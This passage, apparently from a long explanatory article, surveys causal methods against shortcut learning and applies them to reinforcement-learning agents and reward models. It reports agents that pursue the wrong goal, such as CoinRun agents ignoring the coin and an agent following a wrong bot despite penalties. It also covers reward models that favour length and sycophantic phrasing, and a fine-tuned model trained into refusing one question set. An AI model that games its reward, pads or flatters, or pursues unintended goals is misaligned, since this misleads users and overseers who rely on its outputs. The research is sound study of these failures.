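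Risk extrapolation (REx), the method that did worst in Makar's X-ray comparison, trains a model to have equal error across environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes a simple version, which adds the variance of the environments' errors to the training objective. This can mean deliberately increasing the error in the easiest environment. REx can help when only the mix of inputs changes, a case in which IRM offers no advantage over standard training. But it can fail when some environments are noisier than others. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the correct rule has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting that Y equals X₂ has an error of 1 in both, so REx would favour that rule, even though it fails when X₂ changes. IRM would rule it out, because the best weight for X₂ differs slightly between environments. Rosenfeld and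 colleagues show that their failure results also apply to REx and similar methods.

### What each method needs to know

Makar's methods can work with data from a single hospital, but someone must record the patient's sex for every scan. IRM and REx don't require anyone to record the patient's sex, or even to know that sex is the problem, but they do need data from at least two hospitals where the link between sex and pneumonia differs. If women are overrepresented among the sick to the same extent everywhere, that link looks as stable as the one between pneumonia and the lungs. Randomly splitting one hospital's records into artificial environments doesn't create the necessary differences, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations.

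The method in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) needs neither shortcut labels nor data from several environments. It assumes that the outcome Y equals a causal prediction plus independent noise, so the causal model's average squared error should be the same for high and low predictions. The method penalizes models whose error varies with the prediction. Other models can also pass this check, so identifying the causal one requires a further mathematical condition. One dataset cannot show whether the assumed causal structure is right. On real data from gene experiments, the version with the lowest worst-case error in most settings also used several observed environments.

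| Method | Extra information for each example | What the data must contain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | One shortcut label | Both shortcut values with each diagnosis | The causal graph is right |
| Zheng and Makar | Many candidate labels | Overlap for the true shortcuts | Every shortcut is on the list |
| IRM | Environment | Shortcut's link to the label varies | One classifier is best everywhere |
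| REx | Environment | Shortcut's link to the label varies | The right model has equal error everywhere |
| Yang and colleagues | None | One distribution is enough | Noise is independent of the causal prediction |

### Whether causal constraints improve generalization

All these methods give up some predictive information in the hope of doing better when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt tested a simple form of this tradeoff in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables in 16 real tabular datasets by their likely causal role, then compared models that used every variable with models that used only the causes of the outcome. The models with every variable did better both on familiar data and in new domains, even when the other models could also use variables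 that were only arguably causes.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a study of intensive-care patients, provides similar evidence. It includes a proof that using only the direct causes gives the best worst-case performance, but in the experiments the version with all the variables did better. The proof covers arbitrary changes to the other variables, and real hospitals probably differ less than that.

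Reddy and colleagues explain such results by hidden confounding. Suppose an unrecorded factor U affects both the inputs X and the outcome Y, and its distribution differs between environments. The relation between the recorded causes and the outcome then also changes, so there may be no stable rule to find. In their simulated example, Y rises with X within each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward. IRM, REx and Group DRO fail in a similar way. Adding a variable that carries information about U improves the predictions, even if that variable has no effect on Y.

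This explanation depends on the extra variable remaining a good guide to U in the new environment. Makar and colleagues instead assume that the link between their shortcut and the disease can change arbitrarily. Whether the same variable helps or harms could depend on which assumption is true, and the training data may not be enough to tell.

Nastl and Hardt's result also applies only indirectly to Makar's method. They restricted models to causes of the outcome, but an X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, so a model limited to causes could not use the scan at all. Makar's method keeps the effects of the disease and removes one named shortcut, and its tests involve deliberate, severe changes in a correlation. The tabular results are a good reason to doubt that discarding everything non-causal helps under ordinary shifts, but they provide little evidence about a shortcut whose correlation reverses.

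### Whether ordinary training can be enough

Some recent theory suggests that a network may learn to rely on causes without any special penalty. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) show that when causal features are strongly correlated with one another, a transformer's weights for them grow quickly and crowd out the spurious features. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers prove the result for a simplified transformer and a minimal causal chain, and also report the effect in vision and language tasks.

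*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a single-layer transformer that must copy whatever followed a trigger symbol the last time it appeared. If the distances between triggers in the training data vary enough, the transformer learns this general rule. Otherwise it learns the shortcut of copying from a fixed position and fails on new kinds of sequences.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that causal assumptions are necessary for models of any type or size, though purely statistical methods may be enough when there is only one goal and the possible changes are limited. When a model must be accurate, fair, private and robust at the same time, someone must decide which relationships to keep, and observational data generally can't determine that choice.

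Binkyte and colleagues define causal methods broadly, including "implicit" ones that need no causal graph, such as training on varied environments or editing examples. This makes their claim easier to defend but less informative, since much of what developers already do to diversify their data could count. In their simulation of hospital readmissions, a model that used the causal graph to discard variables did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A model with only partial causal knowledge, trained on several hospitals, did better at a hospital neither model was trained on. They built the simulation to illustrate their argument and used only one causal structure.

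The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary training can find the causes under certain conditions, while Binkyte and colleagues ask how anyone would know which relationships to trust. A developer can measure how varied a set of training sequences is, but must already know which features are causal to check whether they are strongly correlated.

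## What carries over to agents and reward models

Makar designed her methods for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards for its own actions, but the agent, like a classifier, can come to rely on something that merely accompanied the reward in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

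An agent that runs past the coin may still touch it by accident, which makes the failure look milder than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which a standard trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and found that they tended to follow shape rather than colour. When agents were trained on one object and then on another, features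 of the first still attracted them, so the latest reward did not fully determine what they pursued.

### Wrong goals, lost abilities and wrong rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it can follow an expert bot that knows the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

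An agent that gets stuck has suffered an ordinary loss of ability, like a classifier that is less accurate on pixelated pictures. Following the wrong bot is goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues define as behaviour that fits some goal other than the intended one, in an agent still capable of achieving the intended one. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage than incompetence. An agent that wandered at random would have scored about zero, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored far below that.

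The reward was correct throughout, unlike in specification gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward its designers wrote. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both failures can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes it badly.

Language models can fail in the same way, at least when researchers set them up to. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The two sets of questions differed only in their labels. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's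 65%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Training had selected Alice's behaviour without removing the model's ability to answer B questions. The result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it arises without a deliberate setup.

### CoinRun in Makar's terms

Any mapping between CoinRun and Makar's setting is an extrapolation from her work. One such mapping treats each spot in a level as an example, where Y records whether the spot holds the coin, V whether it is at the end of the level, and X what the agent sees there. Moving the coin changes how often the coin is at the end of the level, but not the number of coins or how the game draws a coin or a wall. So only P(V | Y) changes, which is the kind of shift that Makar's theory covers.

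The coin is also visible, so an agent could ignore the end of the level without losing any reward. The fault is therefore underspecification rather than a structural failure.

In the original training levels, however, Y and V are always equal. No level has a coin away from the end or an end without a coin, so overlap fails and Makar's weights are undefined. Her penalty would not help either, because any representation that identifies the coin in these levels also identifies the end, and removing all information about the end would also remove the information about the coin. The agent may not even have learned to see the coin as separate from the end. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

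Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, without any reweighting. Such data is easier to get for game-playing agents than for medical classifiers, because a game designer can create the combinations missing from the training data, whereas a hospital has to wait for the right patients.

### Amplifying rare levels

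Including rare levels where the wrong goal earns less reward does not always prevent an agent from learning that goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such levels "distinguishing". Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 of its average score. If training gets only within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce that agent.

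Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train for low regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's own:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected score, π the agent's policy and θ the level. An adversary chooses the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and the policy is trained to minimize that maximum. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible maximum is zero. A policy whose maximum average regret is within 0.01 of zero has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, including the one it encounters after training, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original data.

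Like IRM, this method does not require anyone to name the shortcut, because the adversary only searches for levels where the agent scores lower than it could.

In practice the adversary is imperfect. The researchers tested two versions in small mazes. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again, and the other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. In one maze, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. Unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When ACCEL had exact regret values, it succeeded in all three test environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

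Those exact values came from a program that solved each maze, which would be impossible for most real tasks. The practical alternative estimates regret by comparing the agent's current score with the best score it has ever reached in that level. This worked badly in a game about collecting keys to open chests, because the agent rarely scored high in distinguishing levels by chance. The estimate of its regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the training data contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the edits could create some. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in these unusual levels, which designers may not have thought about.

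If nobody can create such levels, the agent needs another source of information. Trinh and Nguyen let a CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help, which consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The *CoinRun* paper tried a different type of agent, ACE, which got the coin in 65% of levels, only ten percentage points above the baseline.

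### Reward models and long answers

Makar's methods transfer most directly to reward models, which are supervised models much like her classifiers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that

P(answer 1 is preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. If people in the data usually preferred longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad. For the reward model this is shortcut learning. For the language model it is a wrong reward, so by Shah and colleagues' definition the padding is not goal misgeneralization.

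Length makes a convenient auxiliary label because a computer can count words. *Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts answers into groups by length and adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

preference loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′)

The sum covers all pairs of groups, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has two versions, neither of which uses weights. The unconditional version compares all the answers in each group, while the conditional version makes separate comparisons for the answers people chose and those they rejected.

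Makar and colleagues' warning about unweighted penalties seems relevant here, especially for the unconditional penalty. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, an accurate reward model must score them higher on average, and the penalty discourages that. But their proof does not apply directly, because it assumes that the label causes the input, whereas people judge an answer after reading it. Veitch and colleagues recommend the unconditional penalty when the input causes the label, but in their causal graph the useful part of the text is independent of the shortcut. That is doubtful for length, because a fuller explanation usually takes more words.

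The conditional version reduces the problem but does not remove it. A chosen answer only has to be better than the one it was paired with, so the chosen group can still contain both excellent and poor answers.

The researchers tested both versions with Llama-3 8B, an open language model. In the sycophancy test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. In the review tests, language models classified film, restaurant or shoe reviews after training on data where every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The accuracy figures below are for reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts.

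| Measure | Standard reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 answers used the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy, Yelp restaurants | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy, IMDB films | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy, Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The sycophancy result fits Makar's warning, since the conditional penalty removed much more of the habit, but the test was narrow. The user in each prompt had suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true, and the experiment measured a verbal habit rather than agreement with false claims. A prompt would also have counted as a success if the model had used the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers.

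On the film reviews, by contrast, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most but lowered accuracy by about 16 points, while the unconditional penalty raised accuracy. This may be partly because the training data had no positive reviews that lacked the concept, which left nothing to compare within the positive group. Makar's weights would also have been undefined on this data.

For length, both versions achieved better win rates than a standard reward model with a simple length penalty. Stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking, which shows that the penalty reduces the preference for long answers but doesn't show how much of that preference was unjustified.

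*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) states the overlap requirement for reward models under the name "latent positivity". In its experiment, accuracy fell significantly when two features that had been correlated in training no longer were. Overlap may be especially poor when a person's aims influence both the prompts they write and how they judge the answers.

### Rewriting answers

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce shortcut learning without naming the shortcut in advance. Their method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's representation into a "causal" part that determines the score and a "non-causal" part. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part whatever helps the prediction. They report more accurate reward models that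 are less sensitive to length and flattery. It is not obvious, though, why this method should put length in the non-causal part. If length predicts preference in the training data, training removes it from that part, just as it removes real quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds outside information instead. Its method, Crome, asks a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and has it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It is also trained on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, and learns to score them equally because neither is relevant. Crome doesn't require anyone to list the shortcuts. In Makar's terms, the rewrites can supply combinations that the original data lacked, much as randomly placed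 coins do.

With the open model Gemma-2-9B, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 81.2% for standard training. The gain came mostly from safety and reasoning questions. With another base model, Crome did worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions. When inputs were rephrased or reformatted without changing their meaning, Crome's accuracy still fell by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM.

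Crome's theory assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that shortcut features stay the same when quality changes. The researchers note that a clearer answer may also differ in length, which is one reason they added the unrelated questions. The method also depends on how the rewriting model represents quality, so a bias in that model could pass into the reward model.

Makar's group edits the shortcut instead of the quality. In one example from Matton and colleagues, a classifier guesses people's occupations from short biographies, and gender is the shortcut. A language model changes the names and pronouns but leaves the description of the job alone. The method requires knowing the shortcut, as Makar's earlier work does, but the edits are made when the classifier is used, so it doesn't need retraining.

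Changing the training algorithm is no substitute for such information. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn directly from preferences. The researchers planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data, such as a date that appeared only in correct answers. The preference methods did better in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about documents, with roughly 40–48% accuracy compared with 30–34%. More contamination often lowered accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or even helped. The study had no uncontaminated training set for comparison, so the gaps between methods partly reflect how well each one suits the task.

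### Goals without labels

In CoinRun the reward identifies the intended goal, but many goals have no such marker. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but Shah and colleagues note that it also gave informative answers to harmful requests. To build overlap for "harmless", someone must first recognize which requests make informativeness and harmlessness conflict, because an ordinary training set doesn't record this.

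The causal graph may be just as uncertain. An answer's length could influence a judge directly, or the answer could be longer because it is more complete, and the two cases call for different treatment. *Beyond Reward Hacking* acknowledges in a footnote that the "true" causal relationship means the one the user believes to be true.

Agents pose another difficulty because their actions change the data they learn from. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a small world where it was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first the agent was clumsy and trees were plentiful, so chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Makar's theory does not cover this kind of shift, because the agent's growing skill changed which situations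 occurred at all. Weights calculated from its early experience would not have prepared it for a world with few trees.

These gaps limit what causal methods can guarantee about unknown goals, but a bias that developers know and can measure is still worth reducing. Developers can count words or move a coin without first defining a perfect answer or having a general theory of goals. Shah and colleagues fixed one failure in a similar way, by training agents on longer games. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after they had destroyed all the monsters, because short games almost always had monsters. Agents trained on 100-step games also met situations without monsters, and they went back to collecting apples, the only thing that earned a reward.
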